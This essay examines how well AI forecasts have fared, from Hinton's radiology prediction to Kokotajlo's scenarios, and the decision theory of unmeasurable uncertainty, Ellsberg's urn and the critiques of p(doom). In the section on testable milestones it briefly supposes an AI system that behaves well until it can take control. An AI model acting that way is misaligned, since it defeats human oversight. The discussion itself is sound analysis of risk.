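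The ten years have now passed. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that American radiologists earned $571,000 on average in 2025 and that demand for them is growing fast. The Mayo Clinic employs 55% more radiologists than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment in radiology to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. Radiology experts interviewed for CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* attribute this growth to an aging population and doctors' growing use of scans in diagnosis.

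Hinton has since said that he focused too narrowly on image analysis and expected change to come too quickly, but he maintains that he was right about the direction. In The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, he says AI is making radiologists "a whole lot more efficient in addition to improving accuracy".

Gans distinguishes the prediction in Hinton's remark from the advice. Hinton predicted a capability when he said that machines would read scans better than people. His advice to stop training radiologists also assumed that hospitals would buy the machines, that regulators and patients would accept them, that reading scans is most of a radiologist's job, and that doctors would not order more scans once each one was cheaper to read. The advice could therefore have been bad even if machines had become better than people at reading scans as soon as he predicted.

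However, the technology also took longer to develop than Hinton predicted. The New Republic's writer, a doctor in training, said eight years after the remark that deep learning still couldn't do what a radiologist does. So the forecast was wrong about capabilities as well as outcomes. This is also only one forecast, and it is famous because it failed so badly. Huang could use it to support his complaint about Hinton's record, and it is a good reason to distrust Hinton when he calls something obvious. It is a weaker reason to dismiss his estimate of 10% to 20%, because he now says that nobody knows.

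### A story that was right about the machines

Daniel Kokotajlo, later lead author of *AI 2027*, made a much better forecast. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 looks like*, a story of the next five years of AI. He wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that assumed the first was true, and so on, so each year depended on the ones before. He expected the real world to "diverge quickly" from the story.

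The predictions about technology in Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* mostly held up. The story has chatbots that write notes to themselves before answering, then teams of AI models that work on a problem together, and in 2026 "the age of the AI assistant". In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then admitted some exceptions. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded the first three years more carefully. Of 35 predictions, 19 were completely right, 9 were ambiguous or partly right, and 7 were wrong. The share that was completely right fell from seven in nine for 2022 to seven in sixteen for 2024, as one would expect when later predictions build on earlier ones. The grading took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, so the exact numbers don't mean much. But the grader also had the impression that the technical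 claims did better than those about society.

The story's errors about society were large. In its version of 2026, AI-driven propaganda and censorship have divided the internet into territories, and most people stay inside one. Mormons have built a "Christian Coalition" internet with its own email and payment system. The story also mentions in passing "Harris' election" in 2024.

Kokotajlo reviewed the story in an interview, Collier's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), and said he "basically missed" on propaganda, which grew less than he had feared. In 2021 he thought many technology companies were favoring the left in their moderation decisions. He assumed they would continue with better tools, and that conservatives would leave and build their own networks. Instead, Elon Musk bought Twitter, and some companies switched sides and supported Donald Trump, which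 he could not have predicted from even a perfect understanding of language models.

Kokotajlo also got some of the politics right and some of the technology wrong. He foresaw the American fight with China over computer chips, though he put it in 2024 instead of 2022. He wrongly expected AI agents to come out of training on the board game Diplomacy, for example, and he expected new chip factories sooner than they came. Collier suggested that people who expect fast progress underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo disagreed, pointing out that he had predicted hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users when there are already billions.

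He isn't even sure that the propaganda forecast failed. He has "huge error bars" on how much AI has changed political opinion, because the people who run networks of fake accounts do not publish their results and the platforms share little. Unlike the top score on a mathematics test, the number of votes AI has changed can't be looked up, so a forecast about society can stay unresolved long after its date has passed.

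*AI 2027* seems to fit the same pattern. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds its technical forecasts roughly on track. But in the scenario China centralizes its AI laboratories by mid-2026, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete. Nardo argues that people who predicted capabilities well did so largely by extending straight lines on a graph. There is no such line for how the public will respond to an AI accident, or for whether the United States and China will negotiate or race. This explanation seems plausible, but the evidence for it comes from two scenarios with the same lead author, so it may partly reflect that person's strengths as a forecaster.

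### Growth and jobs so far

Forecasters did better on the economy. Most of those Todd reviewed correctly expected AI to have little effect on growth or employment by 2026, as Kokotajlo had in 2021. But forecasters underestimated how quickly people would buy and use AI. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.

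AI's abilities and sales both exceeded forecasts, while economic growth was about what people had expected. Hanania finds this puzzling and asks, "Where is the growth? The job loss?" He accepts that those who said AI would get much better very fast were right, but treats the claim that AI will transform the world as a separate prediction, which has yet to come true.

The forecasters deserve only modest credit for this. A prediction that little will change is right in most years, but someone who makes it every year will be wrong when a large change comes. Some may also have been right because two mistakes canceled out. They expected a small effect because they expected slower progress, and if they had known that AI would be proving famous theorems by the autumn of 2026, they might have wrongly predicted a larger one.

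The early effects of AI are hard to interpret even with data. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. A Danish study found a similar fall, but the fall wasn't linked to which firms had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it.

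### What rapid progress would do to growth

Karger and colleagues also studied what happens to economic forecasts when everyone assumes the same AI capabilities. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, and 38 superforecasters. In one scenario, rapid progress, AI systems surpass humans at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. The table gives the median forecasts of yearly US growth for 2045 to 2049. There is a 10% chance that growth falls below the range and a 10% chance that it exceeds it.

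| Group | Growth as they expect things to go | Growth after rapid progress | Range after rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |

An economy doubles in 20 years if it grows by 3.5% a year, and in about 13 if it grows by 5.3%. No group's forecast came close to the 30% growth that some writers on AI have discussed. The economists explained their modest figures by citing shortages of power and chips, trade wars, an aging population, and the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity. A few listed existential risk as a possible drag on GDP.

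Karger and colleagues split the variation in the economists' growth forecasts for the years up to 2030 into three parts, much as LEAP's organizers did. About 84% came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16.1% from disagreement about what a given level of AI would do to the economy, and only 0.3% from disagreement about how capable AI will become. This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham's 2025 conclusion that people who argue about AI and growth disagree mainly about how capable AI will become.

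The 0.3% probably overstates the contrast. Disagreement about capabilities counts in this calculation only to the extent that different capabilities lead to different growth, and the median economist expected 2.0% growth with slow progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. Because these forecasts are so close, it could hardly matter which scenario an economist thought likelier, though it would matter a great deal among people who expect explosive growth from rapid progress. Karger and colleagues also concede that two respondents who both assumed "rapid progress" may have imagined different AI systems, and that prominently displaying past growth rates may have kept the forecasts close to them. Even so, many of these economists would still disagree about the effects of AI if they knew exactly what it will be able to do.

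### Why nobody can score a forecast of extinction

Researchers can check those growth forecasts in 2050. Forecasts of human extinction are harder to make and to check, because such an event has no past cases, can happen at most once, and would leave nobody to check the forecasts.

Any scoring system that rewards accurate forecasts of human extinction would favor an answer of 0%, whatever the forecaster believed, because forecasters can collect the reward only if humanity survives. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction this century at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%. If humanity survives, their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.000001, so the second forecaster wins.

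If one forecaster gives humanity a 90% chance of surviving the century and another gives it a 99.9% chance, survival wouldn't settle which of them was right. An observer who began the century undecided between the two would end it favoring the second by only 53 to 47.

The XPT's organizers knew about this problem and offered prizes for accuracy on questions that resolve in 2024 and 2030. On some questions they also rewarded participants for accurately predicting one another's forecasts, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes. That gives people a reason to think hard about what a well-informed person would say. But it rewards knowledge of the group's opinion, and the whole group can be wrong, as the XPT's participants were about AI and mathematics.

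### Warnings that change what happens

A warning can also prevent the thing it predicts. In the late 1990s, programmers warned that many computers would fail on January 1, 2000, because their software stored years as two digits. Companies and governments spent heavily on repairs, and very little went wrong. People still argue about whether the repairs averted a disaster or the warnings were exaggerated. If fear of AI leads governments to restrict it and no catastrophe follows, Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% will be open to the same argument.

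A forecast of catastrophe can become wrong because people believe it. Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance of catastrophe if governments do nothing and a 5% chance if they act, and thinks they are as likely to act as not. The overall forecast is then 12.5%. If publishing it frightens governments enough to raise the chance of action to 80%, the forecast should fall to 8%.

Forecasts can backfire in other ways. The New Republic's writer knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of predictions like Hinton's. If enough medical students had done so, there would have been a shortage of radiologists and even higher pay for those who remained. Similarly, a government that hears its rival is certain to race ahead on AI may start racing too.

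Forecasters can protect themselves by stating separately what they expect with and without a response. The forecast still can't be fully checked, because only one of the two cases will happen.

### What can still be tested

One good reply from people who take extinction forecasts seriously is that a catastrophe would follow earlier events that forecasters can score, such as the major AI incident that LEAP asks about. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), a paper on assessing unlikely disasters, recommends a similar check. If a theory about a huge disaster also implies how often smaller ones should happen, people can check whether they happen that often.

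Seismologists can learn about large earthquakes by counting small ones, because both come from the same process and each step up in magnitude is roughly ten times rarer. Nobody has established such a pattern for AI. People who think AI accidents will grow gradually expect many medium-sized ones before a large one, while people who fear a system that behaves well until it can take control expect few or none, so a decade without accidents wouldn't show them that AI is safe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's long debate between people skeptical of AI risk and people concerned about it, participants expected even one of their best questions for 2030 to close only about a twentieth of the gap between the two groups. Nearer milestones can show who is wrong about the next few years and alert governments to trouble, but they can't yet do much to confirm anyone's forecast for the end of the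 century.

Conditional forecasts also help, because they split a forecast into steps and show which step people disagree about. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this with 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters. The experts' median forecast was a 20% chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029, and the superforecasters' was 8%. When both groups assumed that AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the medians moved to 20.5% and 18%, so evidence about AI capabilities would settle most of the disagreement.

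Agreement about AI progress would not settle the dispute about its effects on society, because the disagreement is mostly about what happens once AI has the capabilities. The participants also gave odds on four extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 or a doubling of the world's energy use in a single year. The experts' medians were all above 18%, while the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Assuming that AI progress had sped up threefold, or even tenfold, raised both groups' estimates but did not close the gap. The superforecasters thought that physical limits and human intervention would get in the way. With only 18 participants, this is weak evidence, but it agrees with what Karger and colleagues found among economists.

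Conditional forecasts about policy are the hardest to score. The median economist in the survey by Karger and colleagues thought that a large retraining program would raise the share of Americans in the labor force by one percentage point by 2030 if AI progress is rapid. If Congress passes the program, nobody will be able to observe what that share would have been without it. Economists can sometimes estimate the difference by comparing similar regions or groups of workers, but no such comparison is possible for outcomes that affect all of humanity.

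The last reply is that some conclusions don't need a track record. Nobody has to check an engineer's past predictions before believing that a data center can't use more electricity than it receives. Arguments from physics or logic can rule out some outcomes and make others look hard to avoid. But the firm arguments leave many outcomes open. The limits on electricity supply, for example, rule out some very fast kinds of growth but don't determine whether a system that fits within them can be controlled.

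Tighter arguments are easier to get wrong. *Probing the Improbable* points out that a risk estimate holds only if the theory, model and calculation behind it are correct. Suppose an argument puts the risk of an AI disaster at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk would be 5%. The possible flaw alone adds a risk of 0.05%, or one in 2,000, which is 500 times the original estimate.

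The same arithmetic weakens the case for near-certainty of doom. If an argument makes extinction 99% likely, but there is only an even chance that the argument is sound and the risk would otherwise be 5%, the overall risk is 52%, which is still terrifying but far from certain. In both examples, the risk if the argument is unsound is a guess, and the overall figure depends heavily on it. *Probing the Improbable* suggests having one team estimate the risk and another attack the estimate, over several rounds. This is a good way to find mistakes, though both teams will miss those that fall in a shared blind spot.

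## Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Anyone who admits that an argument about AI might be flawed has to guess how large the risk would be if it were. No statistics support such a guess, and economists and philosophers have argued for a century over whether it counts as a probability. The answer matters to governments because they know how to weigh a 2% chance of a flood against the price of a dam, but they can't make that calculation without a probability.

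### Measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight sorted probabilities into three kinds by where they come from. Some can be deduced from how a thing is built. A perfect die has six matching faces, so the chance of rolling a six is one in six. Others come from counting past cases, as when a fire insurer uses the number of houses that burned in previous years to predict how many will burn next year. Knight called the third kind "estimates", which have neither basis. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do some calculations, but the decision is so unlike other people's that there are too few similar cases to count.

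Knight reserved "risk" for situations in which people know the distribution of outcomes across a group of cases, from calculation or from past statistics. He used "uncertainty" for situations in which they don't know it, usually because the case is too unusual to belong to any group.

A business can treat a risk as an ordinary cost if it knows how often the loss occurs. Champagne makers lose a nearly constant share of their bottles to bursting, so they add the loss to the price. Similarly, if an AI system misread 200 of a company's last 10,000 invoices, and neither the invoices nor the system changes, the company can budget for errors in about 2% of future invoices. There is no such record for the first AI system more intelligent than the people who built it, so nobody can budget for its failures this way.

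Knight didn't think the line between risk and uncertainty was sharp. No case is entirely unique, and someone who compares loosely enough can always find a group of similar ones. He also admitted that a person with a single decision to make usually treats an estimate like any other probability. Still, sensible people rarely consider one decision in isolation, since a gain elsewhere may make up for a loss. He made an exception for decisions that put someone's whole fortune or life at stake, and a gamble with humanity's survival is an extreme case of this.

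He also distinguished an estimate from a person's confidence in it, and thought that action depends on both. This distinction helps explain Hinton's position. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 20% and also says that nobody knows how to estimate it. These remarks don't contradict each other, because the first is his estimate and the second is his opinion of how reliable that estimate is.

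### Probabilities without numbers

John Maynard Keynes went further in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). He held that many probabilities have no numerical value and that some can't be ranked against each other. For example, if the barometer is high but the clouds are black, he thought rain need not be more likely than not, less likely than not, or exactly as likely as not. He considered it reasonable to decide on a whim whether to take an umbrella, without wasting time on debate.

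Underwriters at Lloyd's of London would name a price for almost anything, but Keynes argued that a premium of 60% of the sum insured shows at most that the underwriter thinks the probability is below 60%. On August 23, 1912, they charged 60% for a policy that paid out if Woodrow Wilson won the American presidency, 30% for William Taft and 20% for Theodore Roosevelt. These premiums add up to 110%, so a broker who sold equal amounts of all three policies would make a profit of 10% of the sum insured whoever won. A broker who could find customers for all three didn't need to know any candidate's chances.

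In a later article, *The General Theory of Employment*, Keynes (1937) contrasted roulette with the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead and the obsolescence of a new invention. He wrote that there was no scientific basis for calculating a probability for the last three: "We simply do not know." War came two and a half years later, but that doesn't establish what probability a well-informed person should have given it in 1937.

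Keynes wrote that people who have to act despite such uncertainty assume that the present is a good guide to the future, that current prices and opinions sum up future prospects correctly, and that the majority is probably better informed than they are. A reader who adopts the median answer from a survey of AI researchers is making the third assumption. Keynes warned that judgments with such a flimsy basis can change suddenly and violently.

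Keynes treated measurable risk as a special case. Dow (2019), in *Risk and uncertainty*, explains that he saw uncertainty as a matter of degree and thought people could still find grounds for belief by combining several lines of reasoning.

### Does not knowing mean 50%?

If nobody knows whether AI will turn out well or badly, one might call the odds even. This applies an old rule that *A Treatise on Probability* calls the principle of indifference: when we know of no reason to favor one possibility over another, we should give them equal probabilities.

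If we assign equal probability to each outcome, a list of "good" and "bad" gives "bad" 50%. Adding "neutral" lowers that to 33%. ESPAI offered respondents five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, so the same rule gives "extremely bad" 20% and the two bad outcomes together 40%. The probability depends entirely on how we divide up the possibilities, since changing the list teaches us nothing about AI.

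Keynes gave several examples of this kind. Someone who knows nothing about the color of a book has no more reason to think it red than not red, so the rule gives red 50%. It also gives black and blue 50% each, for a total of 150%, which is impossible. Under the rule, someone who knows nothing about countries' populations should also think a stranger as likely to live in Great Britain as in France, and as likely to live in Ireland as in France. That makes the stranger twice as likely to live in the British Isles as in France. But if the same person had started by comparing the British Isles with France, the rule would have made those two equally likely.

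A numerical scale doesn't remove the problem. Suppose all we know about some measure of AI ability is that it doubles every two to six months. The middle of that range is four months, so under the rule, the doubling time is as likely to be below four months as above it. But we could also describe this range as two to six doublings a year. The middle is then four a year, or one every three months, so the rule now makes the doubling time as likely to be below three months as above it. Both can be true only if there is no chance that the doubling time is between three and four months.

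One list may be more natural than the others, but then the number rests on a reason for preferring that list rather than on ignorance. Knight made a similar point about coins. We call heads and tails equally likely because we know that nothing favors either side, not just because we don't know of anything that does. We have no such knowledge about AI. A researcher may have good arguments for a 50% chance of catastrophe, but ignorance alone doesn't justify that number.

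### Every choice implies odds

Many statisticians and philosophers think that Knight's unmeasurable uncertainty disappears once we look at what people do. Daniel Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, sets out their view before attacking it. In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed to measure how strongly a person believes something by how far that person would act on it. If a person is just willing to risk $1 for a chance of winning $2 on some event, that person treats its probability as one in three, because:

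1/3 × $2 − 2/3 × $1 = 0

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed that anyone whose choices meet certain conditions of consistency behaves as if every event had a probability, including events that happen only once. This idea is central to the Bayesian approach, in which a probability describes a person's beliefs and can be assigned without statistics.

The economist George Shackle resisted this with an example from cricket. Two captains throw a die to decide who bats first. Australia bats first if it lands on one, and England bats first otherwise. Shackle thought the only meaningful answer to "Who will bat first?" was that we do not know. Ellsberg replied that he would gladly bet on England and offer good odds. Nobody could know the result before the throw, but England had a five-in-six chance of batting first.

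A Bayesian can apply the same reasoning to a government that declines to act on AI. Suppose a program of safety tests would cost $10 billion and would cut by a tenth the chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The program pays for itself on average if

chance of disaster × 0.1 × $10 trillion > $10 billion

which is true whenever the chance is above 1%. If ministers accept the other figures, care only about average cost, and turn the program down, they are acting as if the chance were 1% or less. They may say that the risk is unknowable, but according to the Bayesian they have used a number anyway and merely kept it from the public.

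### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg, who ten years later leaked the Pentagon Papers, doubted that everyone's choices reveal probabilities. He imagined an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Somebody draws one ball at random, and you choose between bets I and II, then between bets III and IV:

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
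| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Ellsberg found that people very often prefer bet I to bet II, and bet IV to bet III. They favor the bets whose odds they know. Exactly 30 of the 90 balls win bet I and exactly 60 win bet IV, whereas the number that win bets II and III depends on the unknown mixture.

No set of probabilities fits both choices. Write R, B and Y for the probabilities that a person gives to red, black and yellow. If the person wants the $100 and picks whichever bet seems likelier to win it, then:

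- Preferring I to II means that R > B.
- Preferring IV to III means that B + Y > R + Y. Taking Y from both sides leaves B > R.

Red can't be both more and less likely than black. Changing the prize doesn't remove the contradiction, and neither does assuming that the person suspects a trick, because B and Y would already include any suspicion about the mixture. The choices also break one of Savage's conditions, the sure-thing principle, by which a result that pays the same under both options shouldn't affect the choice between them. Yellow pays nothing in both I and II, and $100 in both III and IV, so anyone who prefers I to II should prefer III to IV.

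A Bayesian could treat this as a mistake, so Ellsberg asked people to reconsider their choices in light of the rule. Some changed their minds. Others, including Savage and other people who had been committed to the theory, saw the contradiction and kept their choices.

Ellsberg's evidence came from informal conversations, mostly with professional colleagues, not an experiment. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve looked for the point at which people become indifferent between bets with known odds and bets with unknown odds, and found that dislike of unknown odds was only a secondary phenomenon. So Ellsberg's pattern may be less common than its fame suggests. But a few careful people who follow it are enough to show that refusing a bet doesn't always reveal a probability.

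One reply uses a simpler pair of urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever color they have to back. But if they may choose the color, they can toss a coin for it. If a share r of the balls in the unknown urn is red, the chance of winning is then ½r + ½(1 − r), which is ½ whatever r is, so the coin makes the unknown urn exactly as good as the known one. This is a persuasive argument against paying extra for the known urn, but it doesn't help a minister worried about AI, because a government can't choose at random whether its country will benefit from a catastrophe or from avoiding one.

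Ellsberg called the quality that puts people off "ambiguity". It depends on how much information people have, how reliable that information is and how far their sources agree. He expected ambiguity to be high where evidence is scanty, opinions differ widely and people express little confidence in their own estimates, and he gave the results of research and development as an example. Forecasts of extinction from AI meet all three conditions.

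### Ranges of probability

When we know too little to justify a single probability, a range may be better. In the 90-ball urn, the probability of red is exactly one third, but the probability of black could be anything from zero to two thirds, with yellow making up the rest. Bet II therefore has a chance of winning between 0 and 2/3, and bet III between 1/3 and 1. Someone who dislikes wide ranges will choose I and IV, so the popular choices make sense. Drawing a few balls would rule out some mixtures and narrow the range.

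A range of probabilities is enough to settle some decisions about AI. In the long debate that the Forecasting Research Institute organized, the median forecast of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12% among the skeptics and 20% among the concerned. Suppose a government used these as the ends of its range for the disaster in the safety-test example. The $10 billion program pays off only above 1%, which is inside the range, so the government can't decide on it from the range alone. A program that cost $1 billion and worked equally well would pay off above 0.1%, which is below the whole range, so the government could fund it without deciding which group is right.

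It is hard to decide whose forecasts should set the ends of the range. A government that includes every sincere opinion will get a range from nearly 0% to nearly 100%, but if it leaves some people out, it must again judge whose forecasts are sensible. More research also cannot narrow a range that includes exactly 0% and exactly 100%, because no ordinary evidence can change the forecast of someone who starts at either.

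Ranges can also make people refuse good offers. Suppose someone values every bet on the urn at its worst case. They would pay nothing for a ticket worth $100 if the ball is black, and nothing for a ticket worth $100 if it is yellow. If the tickets cost $20 each and they consider them one at a time, they will turn down both, even though the two together cost $40 and have a two-thirds chance of paying $100.

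### Outcomes nobody has thought of

Everyone looking at the urn knows the colors, but people may not know all the possible outcomes of a new technology. Knight mentioned events so revolutionary and unexpected that failing to foresee them is hardly an error of judgment, but he didn't develop the idea.

In *Keep it complex*, a comment in Nature, Andy Stirling (2010) uses "ignorance" for the condition in which "we don't know what we don't know". His examples include the chemicals that seemed inert and harmless until scientists belatedly realized they were damaging the ozone layer. In the early stages, this harm wasn't on the list of possibilities, so no formal assessment gave it even a low probability.

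He sorts incomplete knowledge by two questions, which *The policy landscape and challenges of disaster risk financing* describes as how much people know about the possible outcomes and how much they know about the likelihood of each. The answers make a table with four cells, filled here with examples from AI:

| | Good grounds for the likelihoods | Poor grounds for the likelihoods |
|---|---|---|
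| **Agreement on the outcomes** | Risk: how many invoices a tested system will misread | Uncertainty: whether machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2050 |
| **No agreement on the outcomes, or an incomplete list** | Ambiguity: whether it is a harm that people confide in chatbots | Ignorance: effects of AI that nobody has yet imagined |

Ellsberg used "ambiguity" to mean poor information about likelihoods, while Stirling uses it to mean disagreement about what the outcomes are or how to judge them. *Rethinking Disease Preparedness* describes ignorance as knowing nothing of the outcomes or their probabilities. *Back to WHAT?*, a paper on research ethics in the Covid-19 pandemic, uses the word to mean knowing only some of the outcomes. The second definition fits AI better, since people have already described many things that AI might do.

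A Bayesian can complete any list of outcomes by adding "something else" and giving it, say, 10%. ESPAI's five outcomes already cover everything that could happen, because they range from extremely good to extremely bad. But "extremely bad" includes many different events, some of which nobody has described. A government can't work out from the probability of "extremely bad" what to guard against or which early signs to watch for.

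Ignorance extends to good outcomes as well as bad ones. The merchant in Mainz foresaw neither the Wars of Religion nor the scientific revolution. Unimagined outcomes are therefore a reason for caution only if the harms among them are likely to be larger than the benefits, or harder to reverse, and anyone who cites them as a reason has to argue for that.

### What "nobody knows" can mean

"Nobody knows what advanced AI will do" could refer to any of the four cells except risk. When Hinton says that we have no idea what the world will look like in ten years, he mostly seems to mean ignorance. When he says that nobody can calculate the chance of a takeover, he means uncertainty, because he has a definite event in mind. People who argue over whether a comfortable life under the permanent control of machines would be a catastrophe face ambiguity in Stirling's sense, since they could agree on everything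 that will happen and still disagree about whether it is bad.

*The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, which explains guidance for the European Union's food safety regulator, treats uncertainty about a badly defined question as unquantifiable. "Will AI turn out badly?" is such a question. A tighter definition makes it possible to give a probability, but often for a less interesting event. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a Metaculus forecast that gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agree with the figure but think it means little for policy, because the question defined parity as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

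Each kind of not knowing needs a different remedy. More trials will make a measured error rate more precise, and better models or debate may narrow a range of estimates. Neither will settle what people value, and calculation will not reveal possible outcomes that nobody has listed.

### Three routes to a probability of extinction

Narayanan and Kapoor, both computer scientists, argue that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable for governments to use. They see only three ways a forecaster could convince a skeptic, and they think all three fail.

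The inductive approach estimates a probability from similar past cases, which statisticians call a reference class. An insurer looks at drivers of the same age in the same city. Choosing a different group of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which the insurer can tolerate. It is harder to choose a reference class for political events. Philip Tetlock suggested treating a Greek exit from the euro as one of many failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. For extinction from AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.

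They concede that this is a matter of degree, as Knight did. Poor reference classes can still rule out some estimates, such as a chance of extinction close to 100% in any given year, but the remaining range is too wide to justify any particular number.

The deductive route starts from a theory. It works for asteroids, although no human has seen a catastrophic impact. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to estimate how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear weapons tests, with some physics, then show how large an impact would throw up enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. Researchers have no comparable basis for forecasting the outcomes of AI. Forecasts based partly on the brain's computation, such as Cotra's, could predict the date of advanced AI correctly without showing whether people will keep control of it.

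Bates models the danger itself in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* and puts the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%. The contest he entered treated 7% to 35% as the plausible range. His main point is that the uncertainty in such a model spans several orders of magnitude, so an average can mislead. The model is useful because it makes his assumptions easy to inspect, but a skeptic who rejects them has no reason to accept the 1.6%.

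That leaves subjective probabilities, which Narayanan and Kapoor call feelings dressed up as numbers. In the XPT, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less. They gave these forecasts after months of debate with one another. Their written reasons contained hardly any quantitative models, especially of what would happen once powerful AI exists.

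A forecaster who can't explain an estimate might still point to a good record. Knight noticed that when situations are too different to group together, we judge a person by grouping their past decisions instead. He added that we trust people within a more or less definite field. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who has called many elections correctly and now announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe that forecast, and they think extinction from AI is about as far removed from any subject on which forecasters have proved themselves.

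Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on statistical grounds that nobody could detect a forecaster's habit of exaggerating small risks. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, only one event in a hundred falls below 1%, and on those events the two expected Brier scores differ by at most 0.0001. An observer would need about a trillion forecasts to be 95% confident of seeing the better forecaster ahead. With the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, the observer would still need about a hundred million.

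The calculation is right, but the conclusion is too strong, because averaging all the forecasts together hides the few that matter. An observer could look only at the events given a 1% chance. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to 500 unrelated events, and none of them happens. If 1% were right, the chance of that would be about 0.7%, so the observer would have good evidence that the forecaster exaggerates. Gross overestimates of ordinary rare events are therefore quite easy to find. It is still hard to show that skill in forecasting ordinary rare events carries over to extinction, which is the reference-class problem again.

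Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push forecasts up. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so a forecaster with a broad range in mind has a reason to avoid its low end. They explain in a footnote that the rule rewards reporting the mean of the range, while the median might be closer to what we call a true belief. But the mean doesn't exaggerate the risk. If a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%, the median is 0.1%, but the overall chance of the disaster, given those beliefs, is the mean of about 3.4%, which both cautious and optimistic bettors should use.

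### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning. This criticism mostly misses their argument, because they accept that unique events can have probabilities and do not object to forecasts of extinction as an academic exercise or as a help to private companies. They argue that "our experts feel it is about 3%" is a poor reason for a government to limit people's freedom.

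A better reply to critics of AI risk forecasts is that doing nothing also relies on an estimate. No reference class, theory or track record supports the critics' own claim that restrictions would probably backfire, or the claim that the danger is too small to act on.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply in two ways. They could say that inaction doesn't reveal a belief. Ellsberg's urn gives this some support, because people can decline a bet without holding any definite probability. Or they could put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. Either reply would let them reject restrictions without claiming to know that the risk is low. But neither would make inaction safe, and they would have to drop the claim that restrictions probably make things worse, or support it with more than intuition.

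Defenders of numerical estimates also point out that words are no clearer than numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor use this example to argue that numbers confuse people. They add that her figure is about a thousand times higher than what they would call optimistic, which implies a limit of around 0.015%. But without her figure, nobody would have noticed how differently she and they used the word "optimist", and they needed a number of their own to express the size of the difference.

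A second reader of their essay thought the problem was worse than they said. Officials need to know how much a policy would change the risk, so they need a baseline of what happens without it. The baseline for an asteroid is easy, because the asteroid will arrive unless someone deflects it. But AI exists only because people build it, and companies already try to make their products controllable because customers want that. The reader therefore saw no clear meaning in "the risk if nobody does anything about safety". This is a strong objection to an unconditional probability of doom, but a weaker one to forecasts that are conditional on a specified policy.

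Courts have had to decide whether a chance too vague to calculate is worth anything. *A Treatise on Probability* describes two English cases. In one, a racehorse breeder sued a stallion's owner for selling it abroad in breach of a breeding contract. The judge found that any profit depended on too many contingencies, such as a fertile mare and a healthy foal, and awarded one shilling. In the other, a woman reached the last 50 in a newspaper's beauty contest with 12 prizes, but missed the final selection through the organizer's fault. The defense argued that her chance was incalculable because it depended on one man's taste. A Court of Appeal judge answered that a lack of precision doesn't excuse a wrongdoer from paying, and left the amount to the jury, which had set it at £100.

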